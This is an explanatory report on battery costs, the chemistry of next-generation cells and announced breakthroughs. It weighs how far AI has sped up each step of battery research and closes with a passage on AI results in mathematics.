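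By 2025 the average pack price had fallen to $108 per kilowatt-hour, a drop of about 16% a year. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports that BNEF's survey of 1 December 2026 found an average of $117, up 5% from a 2025 figure now restated as $111. The only other annual increase since BNEF began tracking prices in 2010 was in 2022. Prices rose in 2026 because of strong demand for grid storage, more expensive materials, Chinese tax changes and American tariffs. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) reports that packs are still 92% cheaper than in 2010 after inflation.

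BNEF expects battery prices to fall again in 2027. Evelina Stoikou, who leads its research on battery supply chains, sees the increase as a sign that the industry is maturing. As Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, Stoikou thinks policy and swings in demand can move prices in the short run but usually can't change their direction over five or ten years.

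Packs for electric cars averaged $104 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, so the $88,000 battery now costs a little over $6,000. Batteries for grid storage were cheaper, at $89 per kilowatt-hour, despite a 23% rise in one year. Weight doesn't matter to grid operators because their batteries never move, but they needed a very low price before they would buy in bulk.

Energy density rose far more slowly than prices fell. It increased from 80 watt-hours per kilogram in 1991 to 270 in the best mass-produced cells in 2023, when Frith and colleagues were writing. At that rate, just under 4% a year, it doubled every eighteen years, while the price halved about every four years between 2010 and 2025. Electric cars became practical mainly because batteries got cheap, so a forecaster who watched only energy density would have missed most of the change.

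### Why a tenfold better anode doesn't make a tenfold better cell

Most of the successors now in development replace the graphite anode with lithium metal, the material Exxon could not make work. In theory, lithium metal can store about ten times as much charge per gram as graphite. Chemists measure this capacity in milliampere-hours per gram (mAh/g) and can calculate it from atomic weights. A mole of lithium ions carries about 26,800 milliampere-hours of charge. Graphite needs six carbon atoms for each lithium ion, and six moles of carbon weigh 72 grams, so its capacity is 372 mAh/g. Lithium metal needs no carbon, and a mole of it weighs 6.94 grams, so its capacity is about 3,860 mAh/g. A good nickel-based cathode stores about 200 mAh/g in practice.

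Every unit of charge needs room in both electrodes, so their weights add up:

combined capacity = 1 / (1/anode capacity + 1/cathode capacity)

The table shows what different improvements would achieve, calculated with this formula. The last two rows assume a hypothetical cathode twice as good as today's.

| Anode | Cathode capacity (mAh/g) | Cathode needed to store 1 Ah (g) | Anode needed to store 1 Ah (g) | Combined capacity (mAh/g) | Gain |
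|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 200 | 5.00 | 2.69 | 130 | – |
| Lithium metal | 200 | 5.00 | 0.26 | 190 | 46% |
| Weightless anode | 200 | 5.00 | 0 | 200 | 54% |
| Graphite | 400 | 2.50 | 2.69 | 193 | 48% |
| Lithium metal | 400 | 2.50 | 0.26 | 362 | 179% |

Lithium metal stores ten times as much charge per gram as graphite, but replacing a graphite anode with it raises the charge per gram of the two electrodes combined by only 46%, because the cathode already makes up most of their weight. Even an anode that weighed nothing would raise it by only 54%. The same limit applies to silicon, which some manufacturers already mix into their graphite. Doubling the cathode's charge per gram would help about as much as switching to lithium metal, and doing both would nearly triple the combined charge per gram.

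These percentages are for charge, and energy is charge multiplied by voltage. Lithium metal raises the voltage of a typical cell from about 3.7 to 3.8 volts, so the gain in energy is closer to 50%. But if the parts that store no energy make up half the weight of the graphite cell and don't change, switching to lithium metal raises the whole cell's energy per kilogram by only about a fifth. To do better, engineers have to make those parts lighter too, for example by coating the cathode more thickly so that each gram of foil carries more cathode material.

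Doubling the energy density of the best mass-produced cell would mean reaching 540 watt-hours per kilogram. A lithium-metal anode and a 200 mAh/g cathode hold about 720 watt-hours per kilogram of electrode, so everything else would have to fit into a quarter of the cell's weight, which would be extremely hard. Tripling the energy density would mean reaching 810, which is impossible with that cathode because it is more than the electrodes alone could store.

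The two best-known candidates for a bigger jump are lithium–sulphur and lithium–air cells. A sulphur atom can hold two lithium atoms, which gives sulphur a capacity of about 1,670 mAh/g, eight times that of today's cathodes. The voltage is only about 2.1 volts, but lithium and sulphur could in theory store about five times as much energy per kilogram as graphite and a nickel-based cathode. A lithium–air cell takes in oxygen as it discharges, and could in theory store about seven times as much as the graphite and nickel-based pair, even counting the weight of the oxygen.

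Lithium–sulphur and lithium–air cells both have serious problems that chemists have known about for decades. Sulphur barely conducts electricity, so the cathode needs a lot of carbon mixed in. Sulphur also swells by about 80% as it takes up lithium. Worst of all, some of the compounds that form along the way dissolve in the electrolyte and drift to the anode, so the cell steadily loses its active material. In a lithium–air cell, the solid that forms during discharge clogs the cathode, and reactive forms of oxygen attack the electrolyte. The air also needs cleaning, because moisture and carbon dioxide ruin the reaction. Both designs also need a lithium-metal anode, so they face the same problem Exxon did.

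### Spikes and gaps

A dendrite begins as a small bump on the lithium. The bump is slightly closer to the cathode than the metal around it, so it attracts more of the arriving ions and grows faster. As it grows, it attracts still more ions. Fast charging makes this worse.

Lithium can get through even a hard ceramic electrolyte, though many researchers had hoped that a solid would block the spikes. The lithium pushes into tiny flaws in the ceramic, widens them into cracks, and fills the cracks with metal until it reaches the other side. Softer solids such as polymers crack less, but they often carry ions poorly at room temperature, which is why Bolloré had to keep its car batteries at 50 °C or more.

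A second kind of failure starts where the lithium metal meets the solid electrolyte. The metal thickens during charging and thins during use. A liquid electrolyte flows to stay in contact with it, but a solid one can't, so gaps open. The current then concentrates in the places that still touch, and dendrites are more likely to start there. Clamping the cell under pressure helps, but the clamps add weight and bulk to the pack.

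Progress on this is real but gradual. SciTechDaily's *Chemical Breakthrough Could Unlock the “Holy Grail” of Solid-State Battery Technology* (2026) reports that a team at Xidian University in China coated lithium metal with a flexible film containing some particles that spread the ions evenly and others that block electrons. Solid-state cells with the coating kept 82.3% of their capacity after 300 cycles, against 43.0% for cells with bare lithium. But engineers often treat 80% as the end of a battery's life, so the coated cells were nearly worn out after 300 cycles. The USABC's goal for a high-energy car cell is 750 cycles.

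### Solid-state cells in late 2026

QuantumScape, a Californian company backed by Volkswagen, has worked on solid-state cells for 15 years and has accumulated losses of more than $3.9 billion, not all of them in cash. Its main American rival, Factorial Energy, took a different route, as these figures from Pasternack show. The companies reported the energy densities themselves.

| | QuantumScape | Factorial |
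|---|---|---|
| Solid electrolyte | Ceramic | Polymer |
| Energy by weight (Wh/kg) | 301 | 391 |
| Energy by volume (Wh/L) | 844 | 748 |
| Manufacturing | A new process | Largely existing lithium-ion equipment |
| Stage in August 2026 | Making cells on a pilot line | Carmakers testing cells in vehicles |

QuantumScape's cell holds only 11% more energy per kilogram than the best mass-produced cell of 2023, and Factorial's holds about 45% more. QuantumScape does better by volume, which can matter more in a car, where space under the floor is tight. But its cell has a capacity of about 5 ampere-hours, compared with 78 for the one in Volkswagen's ID.3, so QuantumScape still has to solve some of the problems of making a large cell.

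Factorial's choice may be the more important one, because a cell that existing factories can make avoids much of the cost and delay of inventing a new manufacturing process, even if it gives up some performance. Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis are testing Factorial's cells in vehicles. Electric car sales have cooled, though, and both battery developers are already looking at other markets. Starting in those markets would be sensible, as it was for Sony, because buyers who need only a small battery can afford to pay more per watt-hour.

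Toyota, which holds more solid-state patents than any other company, expects to start putting the cells in its cars within two years, though in 2017 it was aiming for the early 2020s. Chinese companies, which make more than 80% of the world's lithium-ion batteries, have begun shipping semi-solid cells, which keep some of the liquid electrolyte. People use "solid-state" even for cells that keep a little liquid, so the batteries in the first cars sold under that label may be a fairly modest change from today's.

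These companies all have materials and cells that work, and now have to make the cells in large numbers, at a good price and with very few defects. A better way to search for new compounds would help them much less than it would help someone working on lithium–sulphur.

### What happens to announced breakthroughs

Donut Lab, the Finnish start-up with the disputed cell, claimed to have already overcome these obstacles. According to Engadget's *What’s going on with Donut Lab's so-called super battery?*, it announced a solid-state cell at the CES electronics show in January 2026 that stored 400 watt-hours per kilogram and was "ready to power up production vehicles now". Verge Motorcycles was taking orders for a $30,000 motorcycle with the new battery and planned to deliver it by the end of March, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that neither company had offered any evidence.

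The evidence that followed was hard to interpret. In March, VTT, Finland's national research centre, measured how fast a Donut Lab cell lost charge while idle. In *Donut Lab Solid-State Battery V1 Self-Discharge Performance Test*, Hentunen (2026) describes the cell as one "which the customer identified as a solid-state" battery. VTT had not set out to check what was inside. A reader who saw only that a respected laboratory had tested the "solid-state battery" could easily have assumed that the laboratory had confirmed it was one.

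The June evidence against the Donut Lab cell came from the battery researcher Ryan Hughes, who consulted more than 20 experts. Every pair of electrode materials produces a characteristic voltage curve as it discharges, and the way a cell swells as it charges also gives clues to its chemistry. The cell looked like ordinary lithium-ion on both measures, according to Electrek's *Donut Lab’s ‘solid-state’ battery exposed as regular li-ion in damning investigation* (2026). It also stored less than 300 watt-hours per kilogram, as Tyson notes in *Startup’s ‘miracle’ solid-state battery actually uses lithium-ion chemistry* (2026). By then the company had raised about $25 million, mostly from small investors, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. A supplier, CT Coatings, may have misled Donut Lab, according to InsideEVs' *A YouTuber Debunked Donut Lab's Solid State Claims*.

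*Donut Lab hits 409 Wh/kg in battery lab test* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September VTT measured a newer version of the cell at 409 watt-hours per kilogram and 805 per litre. Later that month Donut Lab published laboratory results showing only traces of lithium and sodium. *Independent battery analysis issued yet questions remain over the underlying chemistry* (Sandle, 2026) says these results lend some support to the company's claim of a different chemistry. The company still hasn't disclosed that chemistry. If the laboratory analysed the newer version, both sets of findings could be correct.

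The new result gives a carmaker only an energy figure for a single cell. VTT drained the cell over about ten hours, a slow rate that tends to produce a high figure. The measurement doesn't show how well the cell withstands fast charging or a thousand cycles, or whether a factory could make it. In September, months after the promised delivery date, no production vehicle on the road was using the battery.

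Honest projects often fail as well. In *The Hidden Problem With Battery Breakthroughs* (2026), Ferrell revisited energy-storage technologies covered over the previous few years. One company developing a liquid-metal battery had run out of money after 15 years, and another had dropped its own battery to stay in business. One clear success was a "sand battery", which stores heat rather than electricity. Its maker installed a pilot in 2022 and now heats the Finnish town of Pornainen with a version more than twelve times as large. The battery is basically a steel silo full of sand that any steel workshop can build. Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but it makes sense that the technology that needed no new manufacturing process succeeded.

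An older technology can also overtake a new one quickly as its price falls. Suppose a start-up in 2010 had developed a battery that would sell for half the going price. At the average rate of decline since then, ordinary lithium-ion packs would have matched that price in about four years, well before the start-up could have finished a factory. Sodium-ion cells, which replace lithium with a more abundant metal, now face the same problem. When BNEF first included them in its survey in 2026, Chinese sodium-ion cells cost $80 per kilowatt-hour, while lithium iron phosphate cells cost $58, according to Joule Post. Sodium-ion cells may well become cheaper as production grows, but their makers will first have to catch up with a much larger industry.

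Many useful discoveries never become a new kind of battery because manufacturers absorb them into the existing kind, as they did with ethylene carbonate. Holme's remark that approximately none of the weekly breakthroughs come true is too harsh in this respect. Lithium iron phosphate came out of Goodenough's laboratory in the 1990s. It stored less energy than the cobalt cathode and must have looked unexciting next to most announcements. It is now the cheapest lithium-ion chemistry in BNEF's survey, but getting there took more than twenty years.

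## Which steps of battery research has AI sped up so far?

Before a new battery material reaches a pilot line, researchers have to find a candidate, make it, combine it with other ingredients in a cell, and test how long the cell lasts. AI has made the search for candidates thousands of times faster. The later steps have sped up much less, because researchers still have to heat a powder or charge a cell repeatedly until it wears out.

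Freethink's *Microsoft AI discovers 18 new battery materials in two weeks* quotes an interview in which Vijay Murugesan, who leads a materials group at PNNL, described the old way of working. He said an idea "comes up in my dreams or the shower", he spends two years testing it, and the cycle repeats for a decade.

### Searching for materials by computer

Long before modern AI, chemists could screen materials without making them. The standard method, density functional theory (DFT), uses quantum mechanics to calculate a crystal's energy and the force on each of its atoms. If the energy is lower than that of any mixture of compounds the crystal could break down into, the crystal is stable and has a good chance of existing. But DFT is slow. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so a model with twice as many atoms takes about eight times as long.

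An electrolyte also has to let lithium ions move through it quickly. To estimate how quickly, researchers calculate the forces on all the atoms, move each atom a tiny distance, and repeat. Du, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials are Ready for Solid Ion Conductors*, use steps of two millionths of a billionth of a second. Following 1,200 atoms for just one billionth of a second therefore takes 500,000 rounds of force calculations. The distance the ions drift gives the diffusion coefficient, D:

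D = average squared distance travelled / (6 × time)

At a given temperature, the conductivity is proportional to D multiplied by the number of mobile ions in each unit of volume.

Machine learning replaces the force calculation. Researchers run DFT on many crystals, then train a neural network on the results to predict the energy and forces directly from the atoms' positions. The network is several orders of magnitude faster than DFT, and researchers can use it on crystals that nobody has run DFT on.

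*Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen et al., 2024) describes how Microsoft and PNNL used this method to look for a solid electrolyte. They swapped elements in known crystal structures to generate 32.6 million hypothetical compounds, then applied a series of filters, starting with the quickest.

| Filter | Candidates left |
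|---|---|
| Starting list | 32,598,079 |
| Stable, according to the AI model | 589,609 |
| Contains enough lithium and blocks electrons | 8,795 |
| Withstands the voltages in a battery | 583 |
| Passes a DFT check and lets lithium move quickly | 147 |
| Soft, light and free of several costly elements | 23 |
| New composition | 18 |

The search took less than 80 hours on about 1,000 virtual machines, or around nine years of computing on a single machine. Nathan Baker, a computational chemist at Microsoft, says in Science News' *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery* that traditional physics calculations would have taken decades.

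A fast filter can also reject good materials. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most existing solid electrolytes, including well-known sulphides and oxides, would have failed their voltage test. Their models also covered only perfectly ordered crystals, in which every element has its own fixed positions. But many of the fastest lithium conductors are disordered, with different elements sharing positions or some positions left empty.

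PNNL's chemists tried to make three of the finalists and a predicted new form of a known material. Three of the four attempts produced the same known material, a disordered lithium yttrium chloride. The fourth produced a compound of sodium, lithium, yttrium and chlorine (Na₂LiYCl₆) whose X-ray pattern matched the prediction.

The new compound conducts poorly. Simulations had predicted a conductivity of 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) at room temperature, while a good solid electrolyte reaches 1 mS/cm or more. PNNL measured 0.0022 mS/cm at 100 °C, and conductivity falls as the compound cools. Extrapolating from the activation energy that Chen and colleagues report gives about 0.00003 mS/cm at room temperature, about 4,000 times lower than predicted. Pressed powder tends to conduct worse than the perfect crystal in a simulation, which may explain part of the gap.

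Microsoft's announcement, *Unlocking a new era for scientific discovery with AI* (2024), was much more optimistic and raised the prospect of a battery that needs about 70% less lithium. That figure seems to describe only the electrolyte. Replacing two of every three lithium atoms with sodium removes 67% of the electrolyte's lithium, but the cathode of a lithium battery still needs lithium.

PNNL built a working prototype battery about six months after starting on the synthesis. Murugesan called this "superfast", and by the standards of the field it was, but the computer search had taken just over three days. The prototype was also still a long way from a battery fit for sale, and nobody is known to have put the electrolyte into a commercial cell since.

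Google DeepMind had published an even larger search in November 2023. Its neural network, GNoME, predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of which looked stable enough to be worth trying to make. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many were routine variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for any practical use. They thought the method was sound, but objected to calling a predicted crystal a "material" before anyone had shown that it could do something useful.

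The models have improved a lot since then. Du and colleagues compared six of them on 18 solid electrolytes, using slower simulations tailored to each electrolyte as the reference. The Microsoft search used a retrained version of M3GNet, the oldest model in this table. MatterSim is a newer model from Microsoft.

| Model | Conductivity of Li₃YCl₆ (mS/cm) | Conductivity of Li₆PS₅Cl (mS/cm) |
|---|---|---|
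| M3GNet | 15.0 | 18.1 |
| SevenNet | 10.2 | 1.4 |
| MACE | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| MatterSim | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Reference simulation | 0.50 | 0.14 |

M3GNet overestimates the first conductivity thirtyfold and the second more than a hundredfold. MatterSim is within 10% on the first and overestimates the second threefold. That is accurate enough to separate promising materials from poor ones. Du and colleagues also found with MatterSim that replacing lithium with sodium in the Microsoft family of electrolytes lowers the conductivity, which matches PNNL's measurements. A search with today's models would probably have ranked Na₂LiYCl₆ lower. But the reference values also come from simulations, so a model that matches them closely may still disagree with experiments.

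Better predictions for perfect crystals also do little to help with the hardest part of a solid-state battery, the boundary between the electrolyte and an electrode. Many solid-state cells fail there, according to *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (Cheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The models perform worst there because their training data come mostly from the orderly interiors of crystals. Several general-purpose models also underestimate the energy an ion needs to move from one site to the next, although extra training on the right examples corrects much of this error.

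Another problem with training data is that they include few failures, because chemists rarely report the compounds that cracked, decomposed or wouldn't form. Language models can at least collect what chemists have published. Many measurements appear only as points on a graph, so DIVE, a system that Cheng and colleagues describe, reads each graph together with its caption and the nearby text. Its developers used it to extract more than 30,000 entries from over 4,000 papers on hydrogen storage. A team of people would need months or years to do that, but it is hard to say how much sooner anyone will find a better electrolyte as a result.

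### Making the materials

A computer can propose a compound in a fraction of a second, but a chemist then has to find a way to make it. That usually means choosing starting powders, grinding them together, heating them for hours and checking the product with X-rays. PNNL's chemists ground their powders by hand and baked each pellet for five hours at around 500 °C.

The best-known attempt to automate this is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its software picks a recipe, partly by comparing the target with compounds whose recipes are already published. Robots weigh and mix the powders, move them into a furnace and take an X-ray pattern, which other software interprets. If the target hasn't formed, the system tries another recipe. In 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets.

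Chemists soon disputed that the materials were new. Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automatic X-ray analysis was unreliable and that many of the supposedly new compounds were disordered versions that chemists already knew. The predictions had put each element in its own place in the crystal, but similar elements often mix in a hot furnace. PNNL's three failed attempts had much the same result.

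Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that the aim had been to show what a laboratory could do on its own, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns more carefully. This is a fair defence of the robots, since trying about 21 recipes a day, around the clock, is fast whether or not the products were new. It is less convincing as a defence of the system's ability to discover materials, because the software uses its own analysis of the patterns to decide what to try next. If it mistakes known compounds for new ones, working faster will increase the number of these errors.

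Laboratories have since become faster. Cheng and colleagues report that in early 2026 MatSource, a Chinese start-up, set up a platform that uses AI agents and robots to make and test more than 100 solid-electrolyte samples a day. Two of the paper's authors work for MatSource, so this is partly the company's own account. Cheng and colleagues describe such laboratories as prototypes, and say that most AI systems for solid electrolytes still handle information and planning but don't run the whole cycle of experiments.

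If each compound needed only one attempt, a laboratory running 100 samples a day could test Microsoft's 23 finalists in a morning, but would need sixteen years to test the 590,000 compounds that the model predicted to be stable. In a month it could run 3,000 samples. With that capacity, Microsoft could have loosened its filters and tested far more candidates, including some of the kinds its voltage test rejected. Fast laboratories therefore make screening errors do less harm, which may be their main benefit.

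How a battery material is made can matter as much as its composition. Cheng and colleagues describe researchers using an algorithm to choose the conditions for making a known sulphide electrolyte. The algorithm found an unexpected combination that gave much better conductivity and allowed the electrolyte to be made at a lower temperature and in less time. Such improvements could reach a factory sooner than a new compound, because the manufacturer already knows the material.

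### Finding the right mixture

Liquid electrolytes, by contrast, are made mostly from known ingredients that are easy to buy, as ethylene carbonate was. The difficulty is choosing the mixture, because small changes can have large effects and there are too many combinations to test them all.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep active learning and knowledge transfer for rapid discovery*, worked on this problem for lithium-metal batteries. Each recipe could use one of four lithium salts at one of three concentrations, any two of six solvents, and either no additive or one of three. That makes 4 × 3 × 15 × 4 = 720 possible recipes. Their equipment could test 32 cells at a time.

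Their method, active learning, uses the results of each round of experiments to choose the next:

1. Test a batch of recipes picked at random.
2. Fit a model that estimates the life of a cell with each of the 720 recipes, along with how uncertain each estimate is.
3. Choose a new batch, mostly from recipes that look good but with some whose results are hard to predict.
4. Test the batch, add the results to the data and go back to step 2.

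The usual model for step 2, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar recipes give similar results. This works well for something like charging speed, where a small change has a small effect. In an electrolyte, swapping a single ingredient can ruin the cell. Hong and colleagues therefore put each recipe, x, through a neural network, g, before comparing it with another:

similarity of two recipes = k(g(x₁), g(x₂))

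Here k is the standard measure of similarity. Training adjusts g so that recipes that perform alike are close together, even if their ingredients differ.

For step 3 they used Thompson sampling. The computer randomly draws one version of the truth that fits the data so far, picks the recipe that would be best if that version were correct, and repeats this until the batch is full. Most of the recipes that are picked have high estimates, but sometimes the computer picks one with a mediocre but very uncertain estimate, so the search doesn't settle too early on the first good recipe it finds.

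The test cells had lithium metal on both sides, and a machine pushed lithium back and forth between the sides until each cell short-circuited or its resistance rose too far. The times in the last column are based on eight hours per cycle.

| Round | Average life (cycles) | Time for the average cell to fail (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42 | 14 |
| First AI-chosen round | 61 | 20 |
| Second | 88 | 29 |
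| Third | 125 | 42 |

The average life tripled after 128 cells, and 621 of the 720 recipes never needed a test. The four rounds took at least three and a half months, while testing every recipe in five cells on the same equipment would have taken more than four years. This comparison overstates the method's advantage a little, since an experienced chemist wouldn't test every recipe either, and Hong and colleagues didn't compare their method with a team of experts given the same budget. The last column also shows that each round takes longer than the one before because the cells last longer, which makes research on durability harder to speed up.

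The model also generalized to more complicated mixtures of the same ingredients. Without training it further, Hong and colleagues used it to rank 5,400 of these mixtures and tested the top five. Four lasted about 200 cycles on average. The fifth, which contained a solvent whose effects the model could not predict with confidence, failed quickly.

The researchers then tested complete batteries with a nickel-based cathode. The first eight electrolytes kept an average of 58% of their capacity after 100 cycles, and five chosen with the help of those results kept 84%. After the researchers added two recently reported molecules to the list of ingredients, the best recipe kept 83% after 250 cycles.

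For a lithium-metal cell with a liquid electrolyte, that is decent progress from few experiments. But these were coin cells with about five times as much lithium as the cathode could use, and they were close to the usual end of life after a third of the USABC's 750 cycles. The method also chooses from a list that people have drawn up, so it can't invent a molecule, and any new ingredient needs new experiments.

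Dailing, writing for the University of Chicago, describes a wider search by a team there. The team started with 58 measurements, used active learning to search a million possible electrolytes, and found four new solvents that rival the best existing ones. The University of Chicago's *A Big Data approach for battery electrolytes* describes an earlier project from the same laboratory, in which a model was trained on a large collection of published data. The model was accurate for molecules similar to those in its training data but did poorly on unfamiliar ones. A breakthrough is more likely to involve an unfamiliar molecule, so this weakness matters more than the average accuracy.

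Companies report much larger savings. SES AI, which makes lithium-metal cells and sells AI software for battery research, claims to have cut eight years of work to two weeks. Those two weeks can't include a full life test, because a cell that takes six hours to charge and discharge completes only 56 cycles in that time. They could include searching databases, simulating molecules, choosing a recipe and perhaps mixing a first sample. Eight years, however, sounds like the length of a whole research programme, including testing. One of Hong's co-authors works for SES AI, and in that study the first four rounds of testing alone took over three months.

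Microsoft's Jason Zander made a similar comparison about the search with PNNL, telling reporters that "something that could have taken years, we did in two weeks". Those two weeks covered only the computer search, not the six months of laboratory work that followed. Both claims may well be accurate for the steps they cover, but neither is a good guide to when a battery will be ready.

### Predicting how long a cell will last

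Testing cycle life is slow. If a full charge and discharge takes six hours, 1,000 cycles take 250 days. Engineers can charge the cell faster, but this strains it more, and it may fail in a way it wouldn't in normal use.

The alternative is to stop the test early and predict the rest. *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (Severson, Attia and colleagues, 2019) predicted cycle life with an average error of 9.1% from the first 100 cycles, when most cells had hardly lost any capacity. The shape of the voltage curve was already changing in ways a model could detect. However, the model had been trained on cells much like the ones it was predicting. To train it for a new design, researchers would first have had to run a set of cells to the end of their lives.

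Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, set out to remove that requirement, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. Their system has three parts:

- The **Learner** selects which cells to build and test for 50 cycles.
- The **Interpreter** fits a physics simulation to the data from those cycles. It estimates 14 properties of each cell, such as how quickly lithium moves through the electrodes and how much the film on the anode resists it, and how far each has changed by the fiftieth cycle.
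- The **Oracle** predicts cycle life from these 28 numbers. Its training data come from older cells that other researchers had already tested to the end and published.

The Learner then uses the Oracle's predictions in place of real results to estimate the life of the cells that nobody built.

The physics step lets the system learn from one type of cell and predict another. Two cells can have very different voltage curves and still wear out for the same reason, such as a film thickening on the anode. Zhang and colleagues trained the system only on small cylindrical cells of 1.1 to 3.5 ampere-hours. They tested it on 123 flat pouch cells from the manufacturer Farasis, of 73 to 84 ampere-hours, about the size carmakers use. The cells were of eight types, and Farasis had tested them at various temperatures and charging speeds, which gave 37 groups.

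The system used early data from 63 of the 123 cells and predicted the average life of the 37 groups with an error of 7.2%. It counts a cell as finished when its capacity falls to 90%, a stricter limit than the usual 80%. The result is impressive because the system needed half as many cycles as Severson and colleagues did, and its test cells were much less like the training data. Farasis paid for the study and three of its employees co-wrote it, but the predictions could be checked against measured lifetimes because the cells were real industrial ones that had gone through full life tests.

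The reduction in testing time from 1,333 days to 33 has attracted the most attention. Zhang and colleagues assume two-hour cycles, an average life of 1,000 cycles and one testing machine that holds eight cells. Testing all 123 cells would then take 16 batches of 83 days each. Discovery Learning requires testing only 63 cells, in eight batches of about four days each. A company with more testing machines would need far fewer than 1,333 days even without Discovery Learning.

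| Assumptions | Full test (days) | Discovery Learning (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cells at a time, two-hour cycles | 1,333 | 33 |
| Four groups at a time, one-hour cycles | 420 | 14 |
| All cells at once, two-hour cycles | 83 | 4 |
| All cells at once, six-hour cycles | 250 | 13 |

The last row, which applies the same method to slower cycles, probably best matches a large manufacturer's situation. Saving eight months is still very valuable, especially since engineers often need the results from one design before they can improve it. Over five successive designs, the saving would add up to more than three years.

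It is less clear how much of this would apply to a new kind of battery. All the test cells were conventional lithium-ion, with nickel-rich cathodes and anodes of graphite or a mixture of silicon and carbon. The Interpreter relies on a simulation of such cells, and the Oracle needs older cells that wore out in similar ways. A lithium-metal cell can fail suddenly when a dendrite crosses it, perhaps with little warning in the first 50 cycles, and a solid electrolyte can crack. Researchers would need a different simulation and a good collection of failed cells, which doesn't exist yet for a really new chemistry.

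The predictions for unbuilt cells are also limited. The Learner bases them only on the test conditions, such as temperature and charging speed. It can estimate how a type of cell would do at 45 °C from tests of that type at other temperatures, but it can't predict how a chemistry that a company has never built would do. The system's typical error, calculated to give large misses more weight, was 142 cycles for the 11 groups it predicted this way, compared with 56 for the groups with test data.

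A carmaker also needs to know more than the average cycle life, because a warranty depends on the worst cells and on calendar life, which 50 quick cycles hardly measure. The team wants to extend the method to safety and charging speed, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026), but hasn't yet. For now the method is best suited to dropping weak designs early, so that only the good ones go through the full test.

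Other methods reduce the number of tests instead of their length. *Machine Learning Breakthrough Transforms Battery Lifespan Prediction* (Vu, 2025) describes a Berkeley Lab method that works out which ageing experiments would be most informative, much as Hong and colleagues chose their recipes. A company could combine both kinds of method to run fewer tests and stop each one sooner.

### How much faster is each step?

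The table lists the best-documented gains. Some comparisons are less fair than others, because their "before" figures describe exhaustive work that nobody would have done.

| Step | Time before | Time with AI | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening 32.6 million compounds | Decades, by Microsoft's estimate | 80 hours on about 1,000 machines | Strong for speed, weak for the quality of the finalists |
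| Making candidate compounds | No good baseline | 355 recipes in 17 days (2023); over 100 samples a day (2026) | Good for speed in 2023, a company's figure for 2026; chemists dispute the discoveries |
| Choosing among 720 electrolyte recipes | Over four years to test them all | At least three and a half months | Good, but in coin cells and without a comparison with experts |
| Testing the cycle life of a design, at two-hour cycles | 83 days | 4 days | Good for conventional lithium-ion, untested for new chemistries |

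The gain is largest in screening, which is pure calculation, and falls to about twentyfold or less in the two steps that involve running cells. Each figure covers only one task within a step, and researchers still have to build full-size prototypes and test their safety. The evidence for these gains is also strongest for improving lithium-ion cells. AI has far less data to learn from on the electrodes needed for the battery in the opening question.

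These results come from fairly small, specialised models. The general AI systems of late 2026 are far more capable, and could write better simulations, spot a known compound in an X-ray pattern or plan a whole series of experiments. Hardly any published battery work has measured what they add, so the table is more likely to understate than overstate what AI can do in the computer-based steps. A more capable model wouldn't make a cell charge faster, though it might need data from fewer cycles.

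No battery material discovered by AI is known to be in mass production. Manufacturers keep their electrolyte recipes secret, so an additive an algorithm picked could already be in commercial cells without outsiders knowing. The lack of a public success is also weak evidence against the technology, because Microsoft's search is less than three years old, a short time in battery development.

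## What do AI's results in mathematics and software show about faster research?

Mathematics is the clearest case so far of AI doing decades of research in months. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, the AI newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. Astra also solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

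The problems in FrontierMath have known answers. AI has since settled famous problems that had none, including these three in November 2026:

| Problem | Open since | Years open |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, about the pattern of the prime numbers | 1859 | 167 |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1969 | 57 |
| Strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming | About 1980 | About 46 |

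Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*.

The second problem is how quickly two square tables of numbers, called matrices, can be multiplied. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the method students learn takes about n³ steps, an exponent of 3. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of 2.81, and later work lowered it to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). This required a faster method and a proof that no method can do better.

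Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a specification. Good algorithms have existed for decades, but nobody knew whether an efficient one could take a number of steps that doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls this one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI released AI solutions to both on the same day.

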